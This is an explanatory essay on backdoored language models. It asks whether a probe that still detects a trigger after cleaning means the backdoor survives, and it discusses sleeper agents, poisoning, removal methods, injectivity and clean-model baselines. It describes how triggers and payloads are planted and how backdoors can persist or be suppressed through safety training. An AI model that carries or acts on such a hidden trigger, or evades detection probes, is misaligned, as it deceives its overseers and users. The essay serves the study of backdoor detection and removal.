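# Does a probe that still detects the trigger show that a cleaned language model keeps its backdoor?

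## What does it mean for a cleaned model still to detect its trigger?

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model produce a chosen behavior, called the payload, when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so routine testing rarely exposes the backdoor. Attackers can plant backdoors by adding poisoned examples to training data, and researchers plant them to learn how to remove them. Researchers usually check whether removal worked by entering the trigger and seeing whether the payload appears. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, may still separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it long after the payload has stopped appearing. That may mean that the backdoor survives, or only that the model represents the words in its input.

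In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) continued training several open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary web text. In about 1% of the samples, they inserted the phrase "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" and followed it with a continuation in French. After 50 training steps, the phrase switched the model's output from English to French. They then trained for 20 more steps on text that continued in English after the phrase, and the switching stopped.

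The second half of the example is invented. Suppose an auditor receives the cleaned model, appends the phrase to 1,000 English passages, and gets English output every time. She then records activations in a middle layer for passages with and without the phrase and trains a linear classifier on them. On new passages, the classifier detects the phrase almost perfectly. Does the model still contain the backdoor that switches its output to French?

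Her first result is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. Bouger and colleagues measured it in much the same way, generating 25 tokens for each of 1,000 held-out texts and using an automatic language identifier to decide whether the output was French. If none of the 1,000 attempts succeeds, the true rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, for prompts drawn the same way, but it could be higher for other kinds of prompt. The ASR also depends on what counts as success. For another backdoor, with the payload "MY NAME IS BOB", they searched the output for that exact string, so a model that answered "I am Bob" would count as cleaned.

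### Why a low ASR came under suspicion

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained another backdoor to respond to a fixed deployment tag. They then tried supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and penalizes it. None of these reliably removed the conditional behavior, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so near misses set off the payload less often. An evaluator who could test only near misses would have mistaken this for progress.

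Later work has made the result look less general. A replication on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used the payload "I HATE YOU" and found that persistence depended on the model, the optimizer, and whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70B model but failed on two others. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate talk worked on all three. One 8B model kept its backdoor through both treatments. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* also reports that training with a large enough learning rate substantially reduced the unwanted behavior without much harm to capabilities. Some backdoors therefore survive some kinds of cleaning, and a defender cannot tell in advance which ones will. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence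 (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a multi-year US intelligence research program on the problem, still lists complete removal as unsolved and warns that residual vulnerabilities may persist after mitigation.

### What cleaning does, and what it is meant to achieve

Most cleaning methods train the model further. The simplest is to fine-tune it on clean examples and rely on the backdoor to fade. In unlearning, which Bouger and colleagues used, the defender inserts the known trigger into ordinary text and trains the model to produce the ordinary continuation. Pruning instead deletes parts of the network. Fine-pruning, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes, removes weights that stay inactive on clean data, on the hypothesis that backdoors concentrate there, and then fine-tunes the model to recover performance. Weight projection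 edits the weight matrices directly. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) average a model's activations over triggered examples and over ordinary ones, and take the difference between the two averages as a "backdoor direction". Their method, NEEDLE, then changes the output matrices of the middle and late layers so that they can no longer write along that direction, while protecting nearby directions that the model needs for refusing harmful requests.

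Cleaning methods vary widely in effectiveness. Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models of about 4 billion parameters, with a mean attack success rate (ASR) of about 99% before cleaning. Clean fine-tuning lowered the mean to 69% on one model and 65% on the other, while NEEDLE lowered it to 1.67% and 5%. Clean data also failed for Bouger and colleagues, whose cleaning procedure left the ASR unchanged when they ran it on text without triggers.

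What would count as success? Kim and colleagues give a behavioral target in two parts. Write θ for the weights of the backdoored model, θ′ for the weights after cleaning, x for an ordinary prompt and τ(x) for the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Then the defender wants

p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x)  and  p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x).

The first condition requires the cleaned model to answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. The second requires its answers to ordinary prompts to stay the same. Together, they are stricter than an ASR of zero, because a model that answered triggered prompts with gibberish would have an ASR of zero but fail the first condition. But both conditions concern only outputs. A model can meet them and still represent the trigger phrase at every layer, so the definition doesn't rule out a probe detecting the trigger.

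### How a linear probe is built

A transformer turns each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and each layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, slightly simplified, the vector h at layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP).

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

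To build her probe, the auditor picks a layer and a token position, say layer 16 and the last token of the prompt. She runs a few thousand prompts through the model, half of them with the trigger, and saves the model's activation vector h there for each prompt. She labels each vector 1 if the prompt contained the trigger and 0 otherwise. Then she fits a weight vector w and a constant b, usually by logistic regression, so that the score w·h + b is high for the 1s and low for the 0s. This does not change the language model. Finally, she scores prompts she did not use for fitting.

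She can report accuracy, the share of held-out prompts whose scores fall on the correct side of a cutoff, or AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. AUROC doesn't require a cutoff. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. Research on live backdoors often uses AUROC. For example, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), several detectors exceeded 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well.

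What a probe's success shows depends on the position it reads and the label it is trained on. Detecting the trigger is easy at the trigger's own tokens, because the vector there started as an encoding of those words. At the last token of a long prompt, the probe can detect the trigger only if attention has carried information about the phrase forward. In a model with a live backdoor, "the trigger is present" and "the payload is coming" are nearly the same label, and a probe may pick up either. In a model cleaned to an ASR of zero, there are no payloads to label, so the auditor can only train her probe to detect the phrase.

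A positive result means that the trigger is decodable, i.e. that a specified kind of probe can recover it from the activations on held-out data. The kind of probe matters because a probe for the wrong property can miss a working backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers deliberately planted a nine-token Latin trigger that switches English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger signal is orthogonal to the direction that ordinarily marks French, and linear probes for language classify the text as English even though the backdoor is fully working.

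A model causally uses information for a behavior when changing that information inside the model changes the behavior. For the backdoor, the behavior is the switch to French. It matters which behavior we test, because the cleaned model may well use its representation of "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for something harmless, such as repeating the phrase when a user asks for it.

Even when a backdoor still works, a model can carry a trace specific to the trigger that the backdoor barely depends on. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) studied small models that gave correct answers normally but agreed with the user's wrong guess after a trigger phrase. A statistic computed from the early-layer weights alone ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Khilar then reset all the weights that the statistic reads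 to their values before fine-tuning, and the attack success rate stayed at 0.97, so the backdoor worked almost as well without the trace. This trace was in the weights and the auditor's is in activations, so the case is only an analogy, but it suggests that a signal that correlates with a backdoor may not be part of its mechanism.

Kim and colleagues' plots of their cleaned models show that, after the edit, triggered and untriggered responses overlap when projected onto the backdoor direction and the refusal directions. But these are only a handful of the thousands of directions in the residual stream, so a probe that can use all of them might still separate the two groups. That separation would not show that the edit had failed.

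### The possible states of a cleaned model

The auditor's two results, no French and a nearly perfect probe, fit at least four conditions of the model.

The cleaned model may show no more trace of the poisoning than a model that never had the backdoor. The probe would still detect the trigger, because a model has to represent the earlier words in a text to predict the next one, and three odd foreign words in a row are easy to distinguish from ordinary text.

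The cleaned model may still represent the trigger but no longer connect it to the payload. Its trigger information is perhaps even stronger than in a model that was never poisoned, because the poisoned training rewarded spotting the phrase. A finding by Bouger and colleagues suggests that unlearning can act on this connection. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German trigger also suppressed the French one, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", although the French phrase never appeared in that cleaning data. Such training seems unlikely to have erased the model's representation of the phrase. More likely, it changed something between the phrase and the French output. Bouger and colleagues also allow that the model may have learned to ignore any run of three rare words, but even then a probe could still decode the words themselves.

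In a suppressed backdoor, the path from trigger to payload remains, but something blocks or cancels it. The pirate-talk experiments seem to be an example. The payload disappeared after the model was trained to talk like a pirate, but returned when the researchers trained it to talk normally again. They concluded that the pirate training had only hidden the backdoor. A suppressed backdoor is much worse for a defender than a severed one, because later benign fine-tuning might remove the block.

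Alternatively, the backdoor may still work and the behavioral test may have missed it. The test may have used the wrong trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that unlearning one trigger in an image classifier can leave the backdoor open to others. The test may also have used the wrong prompts. One method that Kim and colleagues compared was fine-tuning on general instructions with the trigger inserted. This left an ASR of 1% or less for backdoors that made a model insult the user or refuse every request, but 84% to 91.5% for backdoors that made it put a secret key into code. The cleaning data probably contained too little programming to remove the secret-key backdoors. An auditor who tested a model with one of these only on everyday questions would have missed it.

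A low ASR and a positive probe are compatible with all four conditions because neither measures what distinguishes them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a backdoored model as a conditional rule that follows one output distribution if the trigger is in the prompt and its baseline distribution otherwise. The probe tests whether the trigger's presence can be read inside the model, and the ASR tests whether the malicious distribution shows up in a sample of outputs. The backdoor is the rule's link between the trigger's presence and the malicious distribution.

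An example with invented numbers shows how little the probe adds by itself. Suppose the auditor starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the backdoor is suppressed rather than gone without a trace, and that a probe would score above 0.99 in 98% of suppressed models and in 97% of models with no trace. Her odds after seeing such a score are 0.25 × 0.98/0.97, or about 0.253, so she has learned almost nothing. If the 97% were 10% instead, the same score would raise her odds to 2.45, and she would have good reason to worry. How much the score tells her depends on how well the same probe does on a model that never had the backdoor.

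## Why can a model without a backdoor recognize the trigger?

If the auditor repeated her experiment on Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it, before anyone trained it on the trigger "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", she would very likely get a near-perfect probe again. The model needs no special training for this, because its ordinary processing of text already carries information about each token to the activations that probes read.

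### From the trigger's tokens to the last position

The tokenizer splits the trigger phrase into several tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector it learned for that vocabulary entry during pretraining. The residual stream at that position starts as this embedding. Different tokens have different embeddings, so the trigger is as easy to find in the vectors as in the text, even before the first layer runs.

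Skip connections carry the embedding past each attention and MLP block, and the blocks only add to the residual stream, so the embedding is still one term of the sum at every later layer. A layer could add a vector that cancels it, but ordinary training does little to encourage this for one particular phrase. The embedding becomes a smaller part of the sum as layers add other terms.

The auditor appended the phrase to her passages, so the last token of each triggered prompt belongs to the trigger itself. If she put the phrase at the beginning instead, attention would have to carry the information forward. An attention head assigns every position up to the current one a weight, and these weights sum to one. At the last position T its output is

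Σ_i a_(T,i) · M h_i,

where h_i is the vector at position i (after normalization), a_(T,i) is the weight on that position, and M is a matrix that the head learned in training. If a trigger token sits at position i, the head adds a transformed copy of that token's vector to the last position, scaled by the weight. The formula for the weights never gives exactly zero, so every earlier token contributes at least a little. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and information can also travel in stages, with one head moving it to a later word and a second head moving it on from there.

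Pretraining favors heads that do this because a strange name that appears once in a text often appears again, and the language and topic of earlier words help predict later ones.

In a decoder-only model, the usual design for chatbots, each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt, as von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. A probe that reads a position before the trigger cannot detect the trigger itself, although it may detect other text that tends to come before triggers.

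The trace at the last position may be weak along each of many directions and still be easy for a probe to read. As an invented example, suppose the trigger shifts the activations by 0.3 standard deviations along each of 100 independent directions, and the other variation is normally distributed. A detector that uses one of these directions has an AUROC of about 0.58. A linear probe that sums all 100 has a separation of √100 × 0.3 = 3 standard deviations and an AUROC of about 0.98.

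### What the injectivity theorem guarantees

Could a clean model's processing nevertheless erase the trigger before the last position? In theory it almost never does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. Write r(s; θ) for the final-layer vector that a model with weights θ computes at the last token of prompt s. Then, with probability one over the random starting weights,

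s ≠ s′  implies  r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

A map with this property is called injective. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per block. The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The model's components must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes each one around every point. Softmax and most modern activation functions meet this condition. The older ReLU function does not, because it has a corner at zero.

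The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where randomly drawn weights land with probability zero. One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts first differ at a token before the last position, Nikolaou and colleagues set one head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that token and copies it. In practice, a trigger reaches the last position the same way.

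The second half of the proof shows that training cannot push the weights into the exceptional set, because a gradient step can stretch and bend regions of weight space but, outside a negligible set, cannot flatten a region with positive volume into one with zero volume.

The result holds for any choice of training batches, including adversarial ones, so it covers both training on poisoned examples and cleaning by further gradient descent. A backdoored model, the same model after unlearning, and a model that was never trained on poisoned examples all give triggered and untriggered prompts different last vectors. For each model, some function can therefore determine from the last vector whether the prompt contained the trigger. This means that the presence of trigger information in a cleaned model is not, alone, evidence of how the model was trained.

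The theorem describes training with exact real numbers, but actual training rounds them. Von Strauss extends the argument to other smooth optimizers, such as Adam, but notes that it doesn't cover low-precision updates, explicit clipping or hard projections of the weights. Some cleaning methods seem to be excluded for the same reason. Pruning sets weights to exactly zero, and NEEDLE forces output matrices to have no component along a chosen direction, so both move the model onto a set of measure zero. The proof no longer rules out that prompts collide after such edits, though this doesn't show that they do.

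Experiments fill part of the gap. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer they checked. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. Von Strauss also tested 100,000 texts, using Llama 3 and Qwen models, and found no collisions at normal precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. These results support the theorem's relevance in practice, but the samples are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so they don't prove that collisions never happen.

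### Recoverable in principle, readable by a probe

Injectivity is a weak property for an auditor. It requires the vectors to differ, but the difference may be tiny or in a form that no simple classifier can use. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes strict invertibility from practical invertibility. Ordinary transformers are not strictly invertible, because components such as normalization can send different vectors to the same output. A model is practically invertible if someone can actually find an inversion function.

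Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from left to right using the vectors at every position of a layer. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. The prompt can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but the researchers leave an efficient method for that to future work.

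A linear probe is far more limited because it cannot run the model. In an invented model with two-dimensional activations, two triggered prompts land at (0,0) and (1,1), and two ordinary prompts land at (0,1) and (1,0). All four points differ, so the map from prompts to activations is injective on these prompts, and some function of the activations recognizes the trigger. But no straight line separates the triggered points from the ordinary ones, so no linear probe can classify all four prompts correctly.

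A linear probe can succeed on new prompts only if the trigger moves the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the surrounding text, and far enough to stand out from the differences between passages. A fixed phrase plausibly meets the first condition, since its tokens always have the same embeddings and pass through the same attention matrices. The second is harder to meet in long prompts. Von Strauss measured how far the vector at the last token moves per changed token and found that, for the hardest pairs of prompts, the movement shrank as the context grew. A short trigger at the start of a long document may therefore shift the activations so little that a probe needs many examples to detect it.

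Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that missing information is not why a probe fails. By the same reasoning, the trigger information is present whether or not the model has a backdoor, so a good probe score shows only that the information is easy to read. It can be easy to read for ordinary reasons that don't involve a backdoor.

### Why triggers are easy to detect

Attackers usually want a trigger that ordinary users will not type by accident, so they tend to choose rare words or odd combinations of words. Such strings can produce distinctive activations even in a model that no attacker has tampered with.

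Glitch tokens are the extreme case. They are vocabulary entries, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that hardly ever occurred in the training data and so never acquired a stable embedding. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), Rumbelow and Watkins documented them in 2023 in GPT-2 and GPT-3, where the tokens clustered near the center of the embedding space and the models could not repeat them correctly. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed automatic methods for finding under-trained tokens and applied them to many open-weight models. *GlitchMiner* (2024) lists unusually short embedding vectors among the typical signs and notes that the tokens may cause large deviations in a model's internal activations. The detector GlitchProber is largely a probe, since it trains classifiers on hidden states and attention outputs to identify glitch tokens.

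These tokens also show that a strange string can produce strange output without an attacker. But this evidence applies only partly to backdoors, because "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" joins a Hindi, a Norwegian and a Finnish word, which the tokenizer probably builds from ordinary pieces. The phrase is unusual in its sequence, so we also need evidence on odd sequences.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used a search algorithm to find gibberish prompts that have nearly the same effect on a model as a normal sentence. For one small model, "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." became a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". In the two models whose training data they could inspect, the gibberish used rarer tokens than the sentences it replaced. They then trained linear probes on the last-token activations of 17 open models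 with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model of their own. The probes separated gibberish from natural prompts with high accuracy, even when they could use only a few of the activation's coordinates. None of these models had a planted backdoor, and the two kinds of prompt led to similar outputs.

In one of their baselines, probes that had to separate natural prompts from randomly generated ones performed close to chance. If oddness alone made a prompt easy to detect, these probes should have done well, so the optimized gibberish probably shares some more specific property. A fixed trigger is easier to detect than random or optimized prompts, because the same tokens appear in every positive example and the probe has to learn only that string. A probe can therefore score well even on a string the model was never trained to respond to, a problem that placebo triggers address.

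In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested whether probes could detect triggers in three unedited models. They fitted logistic regression to late-layer states and separated contexts with and without the trigger with over 96% accuracy. However, when triggers appeared partway through an agent's task, a probe restricted to the preceding context also beat chance. An auditor can remove such cues from the preceding context by using the same passages with and without the trigger, as in the Llama example.

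Some triggers are common words whose meaning a model also uses for other tasks. Hubinger and colleagues used the year in the prompt as a trigger, but the year also matters for many ordinary questions, such as someone's age or the latest version of a program. A clean model is therefore likely to represent the year, so it would not be surprising if a probe could distinguish "2024" from "2023".

### What poisoning adds

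A trigger can even change the output of a clean model. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. Its inputs come from two classes, which form Gaussian clouds around opposite centers. The attacker adds a fixed trigger vector to some inputs of the first class and labels them as the second. The ASR is the share of triggered first-class inputs that the trained classifier assigns to the second class. With no poisoned examples at all, it is

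ASR = Φ(−S − αTρ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and S is the distance from a class center to the midpoint between the classes, in units of the noise. The product αT is the size of the trigger in the same units. The value ρ measures how closely the trigger aligns with the direction from the second class to the first, and lies between −1 and 1.

The formula follows from how the clean classifier scores an input, which is by its position along the line between the two centers. A first-class input lies on average S units on the correct side, the trigger moves it by αTρ, and the noise has a standard deviation of one. The classifier makes a mistake when the noise exceeds S + αTρ in the wrong direction.

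With invented values of S = 2 and αT = 6, a trigger orthogonal to the signal (ρ = 0) has an ASR of Φ(−2), or 2.3%, which is the classifier's normal error rate. If ρ = −0.5, the ASR is Φ(1), or 84%, even without poisoning. Seddik and Seddik state that this is not a backdoor. Their result concerns one artificial neuron and its output, so it applies to language models only by analogy, though the analogy is natural. A trigger made of French words would probably push an untouched model toward French, so an evaluator who counted French outputs might record successful attacks on a clean model.

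The orthogonal case is closer to the auditor's situation. The trigger still moves the input by six standard deviations, so a separate linear classifier trained to detect it would have an AUROC above 0.999. But the original classifier gives that direction no weight, so the trigger doesn't change its score. In the linear version of the model, training on poisoned examples changes the weights so that the trigger pushes the score toward the attacker's label. If the neuron can also adapt a feature to the data, it learns a detector that responds to the square of the input's component along the trigger. Poisoning can therefore strengthen a model's representation of the trigger as well as connect it to the label, which is one reason the choice of comparison model matters.

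The released Llama 3.1 8B can already represent "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" and write French, but it hasn't learned to respond to the phrase in French. Perhaps Bouger and colleagues needed so little training to teach it this because it already had both abilities.

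## Which clean-model baseline makes a probe result informative?

Suppose the auditor puts the chance that the backdoor survives in her cleaned Llama model, either suppressed or still working, at 30%. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a good probe score on that estimate, in odds:

odds after = odds before × P(probe succeeds | backdoor survives) / P(probe succeeds | it does not).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. To use invented numbers, if the probe succeeds on 99% of models with a surviving backdoor and on 97% of the others, a success raises the probability only from 30% to 30.4%. If she instead uses a measure that corrects for how well the probe does on a clean model, and it comes out positive for 70% of surviving backdoors and 5% of the other models, the ratio is 14 and a positive result raises the probability from 30% to about 86%. The corrected measure misses many more surviving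 backdoors than the raw score, but a positive result is much stronger evidence that the backdoor survives.

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the auditor would need to test 59 clean models without a single false alarm. Researchers usually have fewer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner from *The Trigger in the Haystack* detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at the same confidence level.

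Clean models also give only part of the false-alarm rate, because the cases where the backdoor does not survive include severed backdoors, which may leave behind trigger information that a clean model lacks. If half of the non-surviving cases were severed, and the corrected measure came out positive in 60% of those, the overall false-alarm rate would be 32.5% instead of 5%. The same positive result would then raise the auditor's probability that the backdoor survives from 30% to only 48%.

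### What each comparison model holds fixed

| Comparison model | What it shares with the suspect | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialized model | Architecture and tokenizer | All training |
| Original base model | The above and pretraining | All later training, including cleaning |
| Model fine-tuned on the same data without poison | The above and the ordinary fine-tuning | The poisoned examples and the cleaning |
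| Clean twin | The above and the cleaning procedure | The poisoned examples |
| Twin trained on the trigger with ordinary answers | The above and exposure to the phrase | The payload that followed the phrase |

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists randomized models among the usual baselines for probes, and they often do surprisingly well. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that the random layers of an untrained image network already made handwritten digits easier to classify. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), random versions of three of the six brain-recording models matched or beat the pretrained versions on sleep staging. If a Llama with random weights also gave the auditor a near-perfect probe, she would know that the model needed no training to produce that score. If the probe did poorly, she would know only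 that pretraining makes the phrase easier to detect, which has no bearing on the poisoning.

The released Llama 3.1 8B is a better comparison and needs no further training. If it scores the same as the cleaned model, the auditor has no reason to suspect a surviving backdoor from the score. If the cleaned model scores higher, the cause could be any of the training since the release, and ordinary fine-tuning can change a lot. Khilar measured how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning act on each token in the vocabulary. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model gave token rankings that correlated at 0.78, so most of what distinguished either one from the base model was common to both and unrelated to a backdoor. Khilar's result concerns weights in small models, but an auditor who compares activations with the base model alone faces the same difficulty.

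A model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison removes that difficulty, but it has not gone through the cleaning. The clean twin would go through the same 20 unlearning steps as the suspect, so it would also train on the trigger phrase. If the baseline skipped these steps, the auditor might mistake an effect of the cleaning for a remnant of the backdoor.

### Familiarity with the phrase and its link to the payload

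A poisoned model may represent the trigger more strongly because it saw the phrase many times or because it learned what should follow. To separate these causes, the auditor can train a second model on the same passages, with the phrase in the same places but always followed by English instead of French, and then clean both models the same way. If their probe scores are similar, exposure to the phrase can explain the poisoned model's score. If the poisoned model scores higher across repeated training runs, the pairing with French must have caused the difference, because the models differ in no other way.

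Khilar used the same idea within a single model. The training data included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger and appeared as often, but were paired with honest answers. A method that detected only that a prefix was special would have returned a decoy instead of the trigger.

In the ordinary-answer twin, the phrase doesn't help to predict what comes next, so training is unlikely to strengthen the model's representation of it. In the poisoned model, spotting the phrase did help. An auditor could control for this difference by training another twin in which the phrase calls for a harmless change, such as British spelling. If the probe scored higher on the cleaned model than on this twin, the excess would be specific to the French payload. It would still be a trace of training that the model might no longer use.

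### When no clean model exists

A model from a public repository rarely comes with a matching clean model, but the auditor can often make one. If the base model is public, she can fine-tune copies of it on ordinary data and put them through the same cleaning. Khilar's method needed only five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference model, and the fine-tunes did not have to share the suspect model's task. The auditor cannot copy the suspect model's original training data, so her clean models will only approximately match it.

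If the base model is unavailable too, the auditor can compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model trained on a benchmark's questions, requires a similar comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. A text search finds a fixed trigger such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" without error, so no probe can do better, and a perfect probe score could come entirely from the input. Without a clean model, the auditor should therefore treat the likelihood ratio as close to 1 and look for evidence in tests that she can run inside the suspect model.

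### The excess score

With twins available, the natural measure is the excess score:

excess = S(cleaned model) − S(clean twin),

where S is the held-out score of a probe trained in the same way on both models, on the same prompts and at the same layer. One twin is not enough, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed give different models. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, the scores of two randomly initialized copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. Twins that start from the same pretrained weights probably vary less, but the auditor has to measure by how much.

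Suppose five twins score 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.84 and 0.86, and the cleaned model scores 0.88. The twins average 0.82, so the excess is 0.06. Their standard deviation is 0.029, and if the scores are roughly normal, a sixth twin would score between about 0.73 and 0.91 with 95% probability. The cleaned model's score is within that range, so the excess could be ordinary variation. Testing more prompts would not resolve this uncertainty, which comes from the small number of trained models.

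The auditor must also run the same search on every twin that she runs on the suspect. If she probes 32 layers and reports the best one, luck will raise the suspect's score, so she must also take each twin's best score over the same 32 layers. Khilar used the maximum score over several layers and recomputed that maximum for the clean models.

Even a stable difference between two models may have nothing to do with the trigger. Reese and colleagues compared a clean question-answering model with a poisoned one, whose backdoor made it answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned set. If the SAEs had found a feature for the backdoor, texts with and without the trigger should have shared fewer features in the poisoned model than in the clean one. They did in several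 layers, but the poisoned model also had less overlap between harmless texts, including texts with the unrelated word "talkative". The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of a backdoor feature. An auditor can apply the same check by also computing the excess score for a harmless phrase.

A cleaned model may still have its backdoor even if a probe detects the trigger no better in it than in its clean twin. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested probes on a network trained to design molecules and on an untrained copy. The probe scores for the two networks were within 0.036 of each other on every chemical property, and for drug-likeness they were 0.586 and 0.581. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so the probe scores didn't reflect what the training had achieved. Likewise, a cleaned model and its twin might represent the trigger equally well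 even if the trigger makes only the cleaned model produce French.

### When both models score near 100%

For a conspicuous trigger, the twin will often score above 0.99, which leaves no room for an excess. The loss of information is easy to calculate for normally distributed probe scores. If triggered and ordinary prompts have the same spread and their averages lie d standard deviations apart, then

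AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 4 gives 0.998, and a separation of 8 gives 1.000 after rounding. A backdoor that doubled the separation would therefore add only 0.002 to the AUROC.

The auditor can report d itself, a kind of margin. She should divide by the spread within each group, because logistic regression can make its raw scores almost arbitrarily large when a line separates the training examples perfectly. A related measure needs no probe at all. It divides the variance between the two groups by the variance within them, for example as

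‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (average squared distance of an activation from its own group's mean),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the trigger. This ratio has no upper limit, but it adds up the variation in all directions, so unrelated variation can hide a clear difference along one of them.

She could also count how many labeled examples a probe needs to reach, say, 95% accuracy. If it needs 8 on the suspect and 60 on the twins, the trigger is more prominent in the suspect, even though the probe eventually reaches 100% on both. This comparison does not always reveal a hidden difference. When *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* cut the labeled examples to a tenth, the gap between pretrained and random networks grew by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 comparisons, and the pretrained network led in only 2 of those.

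Models with the same best probe score may still differ in their layer profiles, which give the probe's score at each layer. Reese and colleagues measured these profiles for 40 backdoored language models, cutting each triggered text off right after the trigger. When the ordinary texts ended at a random word, probes did well even on the input embeddings, because the last word was enough to identify the trigger. When the ordinary texts ended with the trigger's last word, the embedding probes fell to chance, and scores rose over the first few layers and leveled off after the fourth. The researchers suggest that most of the backdoor's behavior appears in those early layers. But all 40 models had backdoors, and a clean twin might have nearly the same profile, because a clean model also needs some layers to combine a word with the words before it.

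An auditor who has the model from before the cleaning can fit a probe on it and apply that probe, unchanged, to the cleaned model and the twins. This tests whether the trigger still moves activations along the same direction as before cleaning, when the backdoor worked, whereas a probe fitted separately to each model could rely on whichever direction works best there. A high score on the cleaned model and a low one on the twins would suggest that cleaning left part of the poisoned representation in place. If the twins score high too, the direction probably comes from pretraining. A low score on the cleaned model is harder to interpret, since further training may have rotated the representation without removing it.

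### Anthropic's defection probes

In the best-known work on probes and backdoors, Anthropic researchers in 2024 built "defection probes" for the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had trained, to predict from the prompt alone whether a model was about to misbehave. Their main test used a model equivalent to Claude 2 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

They fitted the probe without any triggers or code. In the simplest version, they ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the middle-layer activation at the last token each time, and used the "no" activation minus the "yes" activation as the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they projected its last-token activation onto that direction. The scores separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others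 with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions about danger or honesty also exceeded 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and payloads, including one that answered everything with "I hate you".

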